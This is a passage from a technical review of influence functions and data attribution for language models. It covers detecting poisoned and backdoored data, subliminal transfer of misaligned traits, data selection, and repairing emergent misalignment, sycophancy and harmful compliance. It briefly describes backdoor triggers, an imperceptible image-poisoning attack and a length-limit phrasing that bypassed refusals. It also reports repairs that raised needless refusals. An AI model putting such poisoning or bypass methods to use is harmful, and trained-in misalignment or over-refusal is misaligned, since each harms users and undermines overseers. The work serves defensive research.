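Random errors are easy to spot because nothing else in the data agrees with them, but an attacker can add many poisoned examples that agree with one another. If the four-number model had five 10s instead of one, it would predict 7. Each 10 would have a self-influence of only 1.1, while the 1 would have 4.5, so the 1, a correct value, would rank as the worst outlier.

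A query that exposes the fault still identifies the bad examples. For the test value 2, each of the five 10s has an influence score of −1.9, while the other three values have positive scores. But choosing such a query requires knowing what the model does wrong. Many attacks create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, and a person inspecting the data usually doesn't know the trigger.

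People can miss a poisoned example when they inspect training data by eye. Koh and Liang used influence functions to design a poisoning attack on a classifier of dogs and fish, retraining only its last layer. For 335 of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, they could reverse the prediction by altering one of the 1,800 training images so slightly that a person couldn't see the difference. The alterations changed the network's internal features much more than the pixels, so a detector that examines those features might catch the altered images.

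*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) combines influence scores with a check on behaviour. It poisoned 5% to 20% of the data used to fine-tune text-summarisation models, using attacks with four aims, such as producing toxic summaries. It then ranked the examples by the size of their DataInf influence scores. When 10% of the data were poisoned, the poisoned examples were concentrated near the top of the ranking. Checking the behaviour of the top candidates reduced false alarms, which suggests that influence is more useful here for making a shortlist than for deciding what to remove.

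*GradSentry* (2026) looks for backdoor examples in fine-tuning data without a query. It uses the spectral entropy of the gradients, which measures how evenly a matrix is spread over its directions. The results depend heavily on which weights' gradients it uses. The table shows recall, the share of poisoned examples found, and F1, which combines recall with precision and is 100 for a perfect detector.

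| Weights used | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention queries, last layer | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| Adapter on attention queries, last layer | 99.4 | 27.3 |
| Adapter on attention queries, first layer | 51.4 | 20.0 |
| Adapter on attention values, first layer | 100.0 | 18.2 |

With full recall, an F1 of 18.2 means a precision of 10%. A detector would get the same scores by flagging every example in a dataset where 10% were poisoned. The automatic threshold for flagging examples is part of the problem. For the adapter on the attention queries in a middle layer, the best possible threshold would have raised F1 from 25.0 to 66.6. In the first layer, it would have made almost no difference, so those gradients carry little usable signal. Most work on low-rank adapters computes gradients only for the adapters to save effort, which would have made the detector ineffective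 here.

### Harmful data that looks harmless

A dataset can be harmful even when no single document looks wrong. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs even though those outputs have nothing to do with it. In a 2025 study, Anthropic trained students on a misaligned teacher's written reasoning, filtered to keep only correct and aligned reasoning, and the students still became misaligned. Language models prompted to classify the data couldn't reliably detect the hidden traits, and neither could people who read many of the examples.

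Checking documents in isolation can also miss poisoned data that works only alongside clean data, as in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues.

Gradients might reveal what people miss when they read the training data. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a single steering vector (a vector added to a model's internal activations) accounts for the transfer of a trait from teacher to student. Instructing the teacher to love owls has nearly the same effect as adding such a vector to its activations. When the student trains on the teacher's outputs, the gradient with respect to the student's activations lines up with that vector.

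A weak signal that points the same way in every document can become visible in an average. Suppose the trait shifts each document's gradient by 0.05 standard deviations along one direction. That shift would be undetectable in a single document, but across 4,000 independent documents the standard error of the average is about 0.016 standard deviations, so the shift is about three times the standard error.

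In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested whether comparing gradients could identify a hidden trait. They used the datasets from Phantom Transfer, an earlier poisoning study in which a teacher model with a hidden preference answers ordinary prompts and a student model trained on the answers acquires the preference. Their method, GradDiff, is unsupervised, meaning it doesn't require specifying the trait in advance.

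Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the work, gives the main results. The teacher and student were both Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and the teacher favoured Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom. Each of the 4,000 poisoned responses had a clean counterpart. GradDiff's labels for the four datasets were US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. An investigator could use these broad themes to decide where to look, though they don't name the exact preferences. The labels from ActDiff, the comparison method, were less clearly related to the preferences.

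They also tested how well several methods could find the documents that caused a known trait. They replaced 1% of the poisoned documents with their clean counterparts, retrained the student and measured how often it mentioned the favoured subject. Without replacements, the rate was 63%.

| Method for choosing the documents | Rate of mentions after replacement |
|---|---|
| SwapMagic | 31% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
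| Language-model judge | 54% |
| Random choice | 61% |

SwapMagic is the paper's own method. The judge did only a little better than random choice, so reading the documents was a poor way to find the ones that mattered most. MAGIC and SwapMagic did much better, which means the trait depended heavily on a small part of the data, even though those documents didn't look unusual.

Rosser and colleagues acknowledge that the test was unusually easy. Every poisoned response came with a clean counterpart, which an investigator would rarely have, and the effects of changing the training data were easier to estimate than usual. The methods also took a lot of time and computation, which could make them hard to use on the largest models. According to Barlark, preliminary results in more realistic settings were negative.

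One possible reason is that a trait can be present in nearly everything a teacher writes, so there may be no small group of documents to find. *Why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* found that dropping suspicious prompts didn't remove some inherited traits, but having a different teacher write the responses did. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried many attribution methods on a range of broad behaviours, and removing the documents these methods selected often had very little effect.

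## Filtering and selecting training data

People can also use influence scores to decide what a model trains on in the first place. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a small set of target examples, such as a few solved problems of the right kind.
2. Score every candidate training example by its influence on the loss on the targets.
3. Keep the highest-scoring candidates, or drop the lowest-scoring ones.
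4. Train the model on what remains.
5. Test it on new examples of the same task.

If the targets show a behaviour that the model should avoid, step 3 is reversed and the highest-scoring candidates go.

The test result means little without controls of the same size. One control is a random subset, since a random 5% of a dataset may train a model nearly as well as the whole. Another is a subset chosen by a BM25 search for text that resembles the targets, which takes almost no computation. Selecting by influence is only worth the effort if it beats both.

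### LESS

In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) applied this procedure to instruction data, which pairs prompts with good responses. LESS begins with a warm-up run, fine-tuning the model with a low-rank adapter for four passes over a random 5% of the candidates and saving a checkpoint after each pass. At every checkpoint, it computes each candidate's gradient for only the adapter's parameters, which number less than 2% of the model's. A random projection then compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers.

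The score is a version of TracIn's sum over checkpoints. TracIn assumes plain gradient descent, so LESS replaces the candidate's gradient with Γ, the step that Adam would take on that candidate, using Adam's running averages from the warm-up run:

$$\text{score}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i\,\cos\big(\nabla L(q,\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

Here η̄ᵢ is the average learning rate during pass i. The cosine corrects for response length. Xia and colleagues average the loss over the tokens of a response, and long responses tend to have smaller average gradients, so a dot product would favour short responses. They found that this bias made the trained model markedly worse.

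"LESS: Selecting Influential Data for Targeted Instruction Tuning" started with about 270,000 candidate examples from four public collections and selected the top 5% for each of three benchmarks. It used 285 target examples for MMLU, 69 for BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks), and only 9 for TyDiQA, which asks questions about passages in nine languages. The table shows the scores of Llama 2 7B.

| Training data | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
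|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| Top 5% by BM25 | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| Top 5% by LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| Everything | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

Across three models, LESS beat random selection by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and it beat training on the full dataset in five of nine comparisons. The examples it selected also seemed to resemble the targets in more than wording. For a Bengali question about a passage, BM25 retrieved Bengali text from an unrelated task, while LESS retrieved an English question about a passage.

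The warm-up was essential. When Xia and colleagues skipped it and used the original model's gradients, the average score was 46.2, compared with 49.3 with the warm-up and 46.0 for random selection.

### Comparisons with random selection

The later paper *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) separated the gradients that LESS uses from its rule for choosing examples. LESS ranks candidates by their highest score on any single target and selects the top ones, so most of the chosen examples may be close to the same few targets. A round-robin rule, which selects the best remaining candidate for each target in turn, avoids this and usually did better when few examples were selected.

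With the round-robin rule, LESS gradients gave Llama 2 7B the lowest loss on the targets for all five tasks and the best test scores on three of them. But the advantage shrank as the selection grew from 500 to 10,000 examples, and random selection often matched popular methods. Some decline is inevitable because all methods pick the same data once the budget covers the whole pool. When Nayak and colleagues switched to a newer pool of candidate data, methods that compare texts by their embeddings or internal representations matched or beat LESS on test scores. In some settings, training on even the best selection was no better than leaving the model as it was.

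Selecting training data by influence can also do worse than selecting it at random. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026) mixed 5,000 school maths problems from GSM8K with 5,000 general instructions from Dolly, and selected 1,000 examples to improve a model's accuracy on GSM8K. The 1,000 examples with the highest influence scores were all maths problems, mostly with short prompts of similar length. Training on them gave an accuracy of 26.3%, compared with 38.9% for a random 1,000. Accuracy rose to 55.3% when the selection used the same influence scores but set equal quotas for the two sources and for four ranges of prompt length.

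Each score estimates the effect of adding one example alone, so selecting examples by score assumes that their effects add up. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that two copies of an example would both get full credit. The quotas help by making the selection more varied. The size of the gain is uncertain because retraining on an identical selection changed accuracy by up to 8.9 points, and one of the three random selections reached 52.9%.

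Preference data records which of two responses people liked better, and the aim of filtering it is usually to discard bad examples. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of this data is noisy. It reports that filtering with influence functions produced stronger reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences.

### The cost of scoring

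Computing an example's gradient takes about as much computation as training on it once. Scoring a pool at four checkpoints therefore takes about as much computation as training on the whole pool for four passes, while training on the best 5% for four passes takes a fifth as much as one pass through the pool. Someone training only one model could use the computation spent on scoring to train on the whole pool instead.

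Yin and Rush (2024) measured this trade-off in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* by training more than 600 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. LESS was the best method when they counted only the compute used for training. When they also counted the compute used for scoring, BM25 and a small embedding model did better for models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. LESS beat them only when a 7-billion-parameter model chose the data for a 70-billion-parameter one. Yin and Rush estimate that the trained model has to be about ten times as large as the scoring model for LESS to be the better choice. The gradients can also be reused for other tasks, but with a 7-billion-parameter scoring model, LESS needed about 20 tasks to beat the methods that use less compute.

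Newer methods need less computation. Nayak and colleagues found that models with as few as 135 million parameters can select data for larger ones. A 7-billion-parameter model is about 50 times that size, a ratio well past Yin and Rush's threshold. When selection has to be repeated during training, Su and colleagues keep the old gradients and recompute only those of the 30% of candidates that look most promising. This makes each later round of selection 3.4 times as fast, but accuracy on GSM8K was 51.0%, compared with 55.3% when they recomputed everything.

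*ZOIF* (2026) estimates influence from the loss alone, without backward passes. It also skips the warm-up to save more computation, and describes the result as a local proxy for influence. LESS fails without a warm-up, which is a reason to check ZOIF against random selection, even though ZOIF includes a curvature correction that LESS lacks.

*Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) includes the compute limit in the selection problem and chooses both how much data to use and which examples. It also points out that a limited budget ends training before the loss reaches a minimum, which violates an assumption of the influence formula.

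### Wording and layout

The scores also depend on the phrasing of the targets. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, wrote five versions of the target examples for each of five benchmarks, varying only the wording of the instruction and the layout. One version of a maths problem began "Solve the following math problem" and labelled the solution "Answer", while another used "Solve the math problem below" and "Solution".

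Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between the top 5% of candidates selected with each version of the targets. It is the number of examples in both selections divided by the number in either. For LESS, the similarity averaged 48% with Llama 2 7B and 40% with Qwen3-4B. At 48%, two selections of equal size share about 65% of their examples. On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, the similarity was only 13%, so rephrasing the targets replaced about three quarters of the selected data.

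Their method, CIGA, looks for a layer whose gradients are large but change little between versions. It standardises both quantities across layers and picks the layer with the highest

$$S_\ell = \hat\mu_\ell - 0.7\,\hat\sigma_\ell$$

where μ̂ is the average size of the Adam step and σ̂ is its spread across the versions. The chosen layers were all near the middle of the network. CIGA ranks candidates by gradient similarity in that layer alone, then combines this ranking with one based on text embeddings. The embeddings get more weight when rewording changes the gradients a lot.

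The average overlap rose to 58% with Llama and 49% with Qwen, gains of 9.3 and 8.7 points over the better of LESS and TracIn. Gu and colleagues seem to have used the same five versions to choose the layer and to measure the overlap, which would favour CIGA. LESS was still more consistent on TyDiQA with Qwen.

Test scores matter more than consistency, because more consistent selections are not necessarily better. CIGA beat random selection by an average of 2.1 points with Llama and 1.0 with Qwen, while LESS beat it by 0.7 and 0.6, respectively. The difference between CIGA and LESS was statistically significant only with Llama.

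CIGA took 21.4 GPU hours and LESS took 74.1, but the whole saving comes from CIGA using one checkpoint where LESS used four. Computing candidate gradients took 70 hours for LESS, or 17.5 per checkpoint, and 20 hours for CIGA.

### Concept Influence

Choosing targets is harder when the aim is to remove a broad trait such as sycophancy, which no single response captures. An influence function given one sycophantic reply may retrieve documents that share the reply's syntax or subject. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the loss on the reply with a measure of the trait.

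A model's activations are the numbers that its layers compute as it processes a text. Researchers can often find a direction v in them that stands for a trait, for example by comparing responses that show the trait with responses that don't. If a(q, θ) is the activation vector for a query q at some layer, v · a(q, θ) measures how strongly the trait is present. Concept Influence estimates how a training example z affects this quantity:

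$$\text{score}(z,q) = -\,\nabla\big(v\cdot a(q,\theta)\big)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

With this sign, a positive score means training on z strengthens the trait. The choice of query still matters, because the formula measures the trait while the model processes the query. Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's responses that showed the trait most strongly as queries.

Their two faster methods leave out most of this calculation. If we ignore the curvature and the way parameters link the activations of different texts, what remains is how far training on z would push the activations along v. Projection Difference estimates the push by comparing the training response y with the model's own response y′ to the same prompt x:

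$$v\cdot\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

Vector Filter drops the second term and scores an example by v · a(x, y), so the model doesn't have to generate a response. For 1,000 examples, an ordinary influence function took 1,161 seconds and Concept Influence took 1,170. Projection Difference took 142 seconds and Vector Filter took 57, respectively 8.2 and 20.4 times as fast as the ordinary influence function. These times exclude preparing the inverse curvature, so the full difference is larger.

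The main tests concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in general. Kowal and colleagues used four datasets: biased political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and maths problems with wrong solutions. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each, removed the highest-scoring examples, fine-tuned again, and had a language model rate the responses from 0 to 100 for evil or sycophancy.

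Kowal and colleagues found that removing the flagged examples substantially reduced the unwanted trait. For evil in Qwen, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets, but for sycophancy, Projection Difference was better on opinions and medical advice. The researchers also trained on only the most influential examples. In their summary of the work, they report that the full insecure-code dataset gave an evil score of about 1, while the selected part gave about 10. A small part of the data can therefore cause most of the harm, and harmless examples may dilute its effect.

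The fast methods did well when the training data resembled the behaviour being tested, as with dangerous medical advice and evil, but much worse otherwise. On the maths data, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and Projection Difference became less reliable than the influence methods. This is probably because a wrong sum doesn't look evil, so its activations don't point along v, even though training on many wrong sums moves the model in that direction. Gradients can detect this effect because they describe how training would change the model.

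One experiment grouped the training data with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into interpretable features, to see what kinds of text mattered. One query was a response about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The ordinary influence function gave the highest scores to features for legal terms, tax relief and restaurants. Concept Influence gave higher scores to features for historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, and removing data by these features also reduced the evil score more.

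In a toy experiment, researchers trained a model with 33 million parameters to produce hostile text after a trigger. They identified features that had appeared during this training, without using the trigger, and then ranked the data by its influence on those features. The area under the precision-recall curve was up to 0.946, compared with about 0.5 for a random ranking.

Half the examples in these datasets are harmful, which makes filtering unusually easy. A more realistic test used OASST1, a collection of real conversations with an assistant, about 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on MTBench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same MTBench score and an evil score of 0.8.

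This is a good result for the fastest method, but a difference of 1.5 points out of 100 is small. Training on any 5% of the data changes a model less than training on all of it, so the result has to be compared with training on a random 5%.

### Other attempts to filter out behaviour

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also filters data that causes emergent misalignment and finds that scores from the model being trained generally work best. Filtering with scores from other models, including those from other families, still achieves part of the effect. A model that needs less compute could therefore do the scoring, though less accurately.

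Subliminal learning is harder to prevent. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that attribution does not reliably filter it out. Removing individual tokens worked much better than removing whole examples. EK-FAC was slightly worse at choosing which tokens to remove than a simpler baseline, which removes tokens where teachers with different traits would diverge.

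Quirke and colleagues also filtered tokens, using MAGIC. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly hazardous biology texts, and scored each token by its influence on a test of biosecurity knowledge. Retraining without the most influential 10% of tokens raised the loss on the test by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. This difference is convincing evidence that MAGIC found tokens that mattered. But a rise of 0.062 makes a correct answer only about 6% less probable, so most of the knowledge probably remained.

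### Why old scores mislead a large filter

An influence score describes a small change to one model trained on one dataset, but filtering out many examples changes both the model and the dataset. The four-number model, which predicts the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, shows the problem. For the test value 2, the influence scores rank 1 first, then 2, 3 and 10.

| Values kept | Choice by original scores | Loss | Best choice | Loss |
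|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 0.125 | 1, 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

Dropping the 10 makes the prediction perfect, but every further cut makes it worse. The 1 had the highest score because it offset the 10. Once the 10 is gone, the 1 only pulls the prediction too low. Exact leave-one-out effects would lead to the same choices, since they rank the values in the same order. Recomputing the scores after the first cut would have helped, because all three would then be zero, leaving no reason to filter further.

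Scores also change as training continues. Su and colleagues compared scores based on old candidate gradients with fully recomputed ones. After 40 training steps, the rank correlation was still between 0.95 and 0.99, but 10% to 22% of the top tenth had changed, and after 240 steps 31% had changed. A high overall correlation can therefore hide many changes near the cut-off, where they affect the selection. The model trained on random Dolly examples during these steps, so the figures don't include the effect of the filter.

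*An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found similar changes over a much longer run. It scored data at five checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter code model, from 20 billion to 100 billion training tokens. The most useful data changed as the model learned, though less towards the end, and differed between programming tasks, even those in the same language. A filter fixed at the start would therefore have been unsuitable for the later stages and for some of the tasks.

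### Selecting pretraining data

Several methods therefore select pretraining data while the model trains. *OptiSelect* (2026) describes MATES, which trains a small model to predict influence and updates it periodically, and GREATS, which scores candidates by how well their gradients align with the targets' gradients. *OPUS* (2026) repeats the selection at every step and measures the update the optimiser would actually make. It then samples from the candidates instead of always taking the highest-scoring ones, which should reduce the risk of a collapse like the one on GSM8K. *OptiSelect* itself studies how the choice of optimiser changes which data such methods select.

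*BLISS* (2025) trains a small scoring model without relying on any existing pretrained model, and accounts for how a model changes as it learns from the selected data. The scoring model then rates the whole corpus once. This takes much less computation than computing a gradient for every document, but the scores are not updated afterward.

Whether selection saves compute overall in pretraining depends on how often people reuse the filtered data. Filtering with In-Run Data Shapley made a later run about a quarter shorter, but computing the values took a training run at half the normal speed. It therefore takes eight later runs to recover that compute, or four if the first model is itself useful. Jiao and colleagues found in DATE-LM that a text classifier, which needs little compute, is also a strong competitor.

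## Correcting wrong predictions and unwanted behaviour

A repair starts from something the model has already got wrong, such as a misclassified patient or a harmful reply, and changes the training data behind it. The usual loop has five steps:

1. Score the training examples by their influence on the loss on the correct output.
2. Read the most harmful ones and look for a fault.
3. Delete them, change their weight, correct their labels or rewrite them.
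4. Retrain the model, or adjust its parameters directly.
5. Test the original error, similar new cases and the model's other abilities.

The last step is to check that the repair meets three conditions. It must work better than making the same change to an equal number of randomly chosen examples, because any change to the data changes the model somewhat. It must not cause new errors elsewhere. It must also hold across several random seeds, because two training runs on identical data can differ by more than the repair's effect.

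### The hospital case

The first two steps worked in Koh and Liang's experiment with hospital readmissions. After they deleted 20 children's records from the training data, the model misclassified many other children. They used influence scores to trace one of these errors to the four children left in the training data, then calculated how changing each feature of those four records would affect the loss on the misclassified child. The feature that marks a patient as a child accounted for a significant part of the influence, so someone who didn't know about the deletion would have good reason to check how the data represent children.

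Koh and Liang diagnose the problem but don't report a repair. Deleting the three harmful records would leave only one child, who did not return to hospital, and the model might then underestimate the risk for children instead. The right repair is to put the 20 missing records back. Influence scores can only rank examples that are in the training set, so a person has to notice what is missing.

### Deleting, reweighting and relabelling

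Suppose we replace a training example z with a corrected version z′. Koh and Liang estimate the resulting shift in the parameters by removing one and adding the other:

$$\delta \approx \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\big(\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) - \nabla L(z',\hat\theta)\big)$$

Suppose someone suspects that the 10 in the four-number model is a typo for 1.0. The table compares four repairs for the test value 2 and shows how each affects the loss on the test value 8.

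| Change | Estimated shift | Actual shift | Loss on 2 | Loss on 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Double the weight of the 1 | −0.75 | −0.6 | 0.98 | 10.58 |
| Halve the weight of the 10 | −0.75 | −0.86 | 0.65 | 11.80 |
| Delete the 10 | −1.5 | −2 | 0 | 18 |
| Correct the 10 to 1 | −2.25 | −2.25 | 0.03 | 19.53 |

Correcting the 10 moves the prediction furthest, because deletion only removes its upward pull, while the corrected value also pulls the prediction down. The estimate for the correction is also exact, because there are still four values and the curvature stays the same. This holds for any label change in linear regression, where the curvature depends only on the inputs.

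Every change that improves the model on the 2 makes it worse on the 8, so such a change is acceptable only if the 10 really was an error.

### Adjusting the parameters without retraining

We can also apply the estimated shift to the model itself. To subtract the estimated effect of a group of examples S, we compute

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z\in S} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

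This leaves a quarter of the 10's effect in place. Such an underestimate may not matter for a ranking, but here it leaves the model only partly repaired. The update also removes almost none of a memorised example's effect, because the example's gradient is close to zero.

In a neural network, the update can move the parameters in the wrong direction. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) found a direction with a curvature of about −5 in a ResNet whose regularisation was only about 10⁻⁴. Damping of that size leaves the curvature negative, so the inverse Hessian reverses the step along that direction.

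They also prove that the formula can describe a real solution without convexity. If the Hessian is invertible at a stationary point of the loss, a small change to the data produces a new stationary point nearby. But retraining may not end there, because small differences between two runs can grow. With a curvature of −0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, for example, each step multiplies the difference by 1.05, so it is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. In experiments with ResNet and the language model BERT, influence functions predicted the change in the parameters only for a limited number of steps, even without randomness in training.

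Schioppa and colleagues used influence functions to find influential training examples, then took a few fine-tuning steps on them, which corrected wrong predictions in language and image tasks. This is much faster than retraining, but it doesn't change the training data, so the next model trained on that data may make the same error.

Other methods try to improve the update. *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (2023) aims to correct inaccurate estimates used for editing models. LANCET, the method in *Correcting Large Language Model Behavior via Influence Function* (2024), uses influence functions to find the examples behind inappropriate behaviour, then trains the model on information from their ranking. The paper compares LANCET with unlearning and human correction, and reports that it corrected behaviour effectively.

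### Rewriting the responses

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested deletion, reweighting and rewriting on the same influential examples. They wanted to change abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world.

They fine-tuned four open models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters on the same 64,000 examples. They then used EK-FAC to rank the examples by their influence on 300 short abstentions, and took 1,600 examples, or 2.5% of the data, from each end of the ranking. In one of the supposedly helpful examples, the assistant declines to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland. In one of the supposedly harmful examples, it confidently compares two pieces of music, although the user had asked whether this was "something you know".

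Luo and colleagues then changed one group at a time. They deleted the examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and replaced the responses. The new responses were stock abstentions or, to push the model the other way, stock promises to comply. After each change they retrained from the base model with the data in the same order, and they repeated the procedure with random examples.

Deleting examples or doubling their weights had erratic effects. These changes didn't reliably work better than the same changes to random examples, and sometimes moved abstention in the wrong direction. Using other weights, or changing 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600, didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

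Rewriting worked much better. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the researchers replaced responses with abstentions.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
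| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

During training, rewriting the helpful examples often caused a large early rise that gradually faded, while the effect of rewriting the harmful ones could appear more slowly and keep growing at later checkpoints. In Gemma, however, rewriting the helpful examples had the larger final effect. Replacing responses with promises to comply made the models abstain less. Rewriting more examples generally strengthened the effect in both directions.

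The side effects are larger than the table suggests. In OLMo2-7B, rewriting the harmful examples raised abstention on unanswerable questions by 16 points, but the model's overall accuracy in deciding when to abstain stayed at 70%. The increase in abstentions must therefore have included roughly as many unnecessary ones as correct ones. Other abilities were less affected. OLMo2-1B's score on school maths problems fell from 38.7% to about 36%, but rewriting random examples caused a similar drop.

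Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests. Rewriting the helpful examples as refusals raised the model's safety score on one set of jailbreak prompts from 79% to 88%, while rewriting random examples raised it only to 80%. But the repair fails the condition of causing no wider harm, because the model's score on XSTest, which checks that a model doesn't refuse harmless requests, fell from 52% to 25%.

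### Right examples or weak scores

Luo and colleagues conclude that the examples identified by influence scores were useful, but that reweighting was a poor way to use them. In support of this, the same stock abstentions had a larger effect when they replaced responses to influential prompts than when they replaced responses to random ones. In OLMo2-1B, rewriting examples selected by influence scores also worked better than rewriting those selected by TRAK, gradient dot products or training loss.

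The formula for replacing an example suggests why deletion was weaker. The gradient is small for a response the model has already learned and large for an unfamiliar new one. Deletion also leaves 62,400 other examples, many of which may teach the same behaviour.

However, the scores did not reliably predict the effects of deletion and reweighting, so the success of rewriting doesn't show that the scores are accurate. Their signs were little help in choosing which responses to rewrite as abstentions, since rewriting either end of the ranking increased abstention. In OLMo2-1B, ranking by absolute score was also among the best methods. The scores seem to have been more reliable for finding prompts related to abstention than for determining whether the original responses had encouraged or discouraged it.

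Li and colleagues took the poor results of influence functions on language models as a reason to look for other ways to find influential examples. For rewriting, a method that finds the relevant prompts may be good enough. It may not need scores from the model being corrected, since OLMo2-1B's ranking generally beat random selection on the other three models too.

The choice of examples didn't always matter, though. When Luo and colleagues replaced responses with promises to comply, the score on the same jailbreak prompts fell to 33% with helpful examples and to 35% with random ones, so nearly all of the drop came from the new responses.

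### Repairs confirmed by retraining

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) repairs a fault that arose during ordinary training. Before preference training, OLMo 2 7B refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time if the user added "no more than 50 words".

To find the cause, the researchers took 150 prompts on which the behaviour had changed and compared the model's activations for responses from before and after preference training. They looked for training pairs in which the accepted and rejected responses differed in the same direction. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

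The researchers repeated the preference training with three different repairs and tested each on 120 prompts from real conversations:

- Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked of 378,000 pairs reduced harmful responses by 63%.
- Swapping the accepted and rejected labels of those pairs reduced them by 78%.
- Removing all data from four of the 20 models that had written the responses reduced them by 84%.

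As in the four-number model, correcting the labels had a larger effect than deleting the examples. It also slightly lowered the score on school maths problems, and both repairs made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Ranking the pairs with a version of LESS adapted to preference data worked less well than the activation method at 30,000 pairs, though better for the smallest removals, and it took 128 GPU hours compared with 12. These results are good evidence for the repair loop, but weaker evidence for gradient-based influence scores.

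Outsiders can rarely attempt such a repair, because it requires the training data, the earlier checkpoint and the training recipe. Ai2 (2026) publishes all of these for its Olmo models. It also describes how Goodfire later traced part of a similar rise in harmful compliance in Olmo 3 to individual preference pairs.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* gives better evidence on stability, with 12 training runs for each filter. A model fine-tuned on bad career advice gave misaligned answers 45% of the time. Removing the most influential 20% of the examples lowered this to about 40%, while removing a random 20% barely changed it. Removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The scores were therefore informative, but removing the most influential examples still left the model badly misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the data produced about as much misalignment as training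 on all of it.

Such redundancy could explain why EK-FAC did little better than random removal in an experiment by Rosser and Lee. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, then removed half of the mixture. Removing a random half lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7% to 13.9%, and removing the half chosen by EK-FAC lowered it to 12.2%. EK-FAC left 1,751 of the risky examples in place. A language model that rated each example missed only 163, and removing the half it chose lowered the rate to zero.

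In their tests on broad behaviours, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours, including telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained such a phrase, yet removing the 10% that each method ranked highest didn't make the model say it less. Their filters clearly beat random removal only for refusal.

Rewriting failed here too, as removing the bold markers from the training data did not reduce the share of answers that used bold. Training only on coding problems also brought out most of the behaviours, although it did not increase refusal. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits at an earlier stage, and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brings them out. If so, the fine-tuning data contain no small group of examples that cause these habits and could be corrected.

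One alternative is to leave the examples in place and change what the model learns from them. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of the prompts used to train Llama 3.1 8B, then tried four repairs during preference training. The first removed the tokens that expressed the trait, and the second subtracted a score for the trait from the reward. The third added an instruction to show the trait during training, so that the model would associate the trait with the instruction instead of learning it as a general habit. The fourth pushed the model's activations towards the trait, with a similar aim. All four substantially reduced the traits overall, but removing tokens was less reliable for broad traits spread through a whole response.
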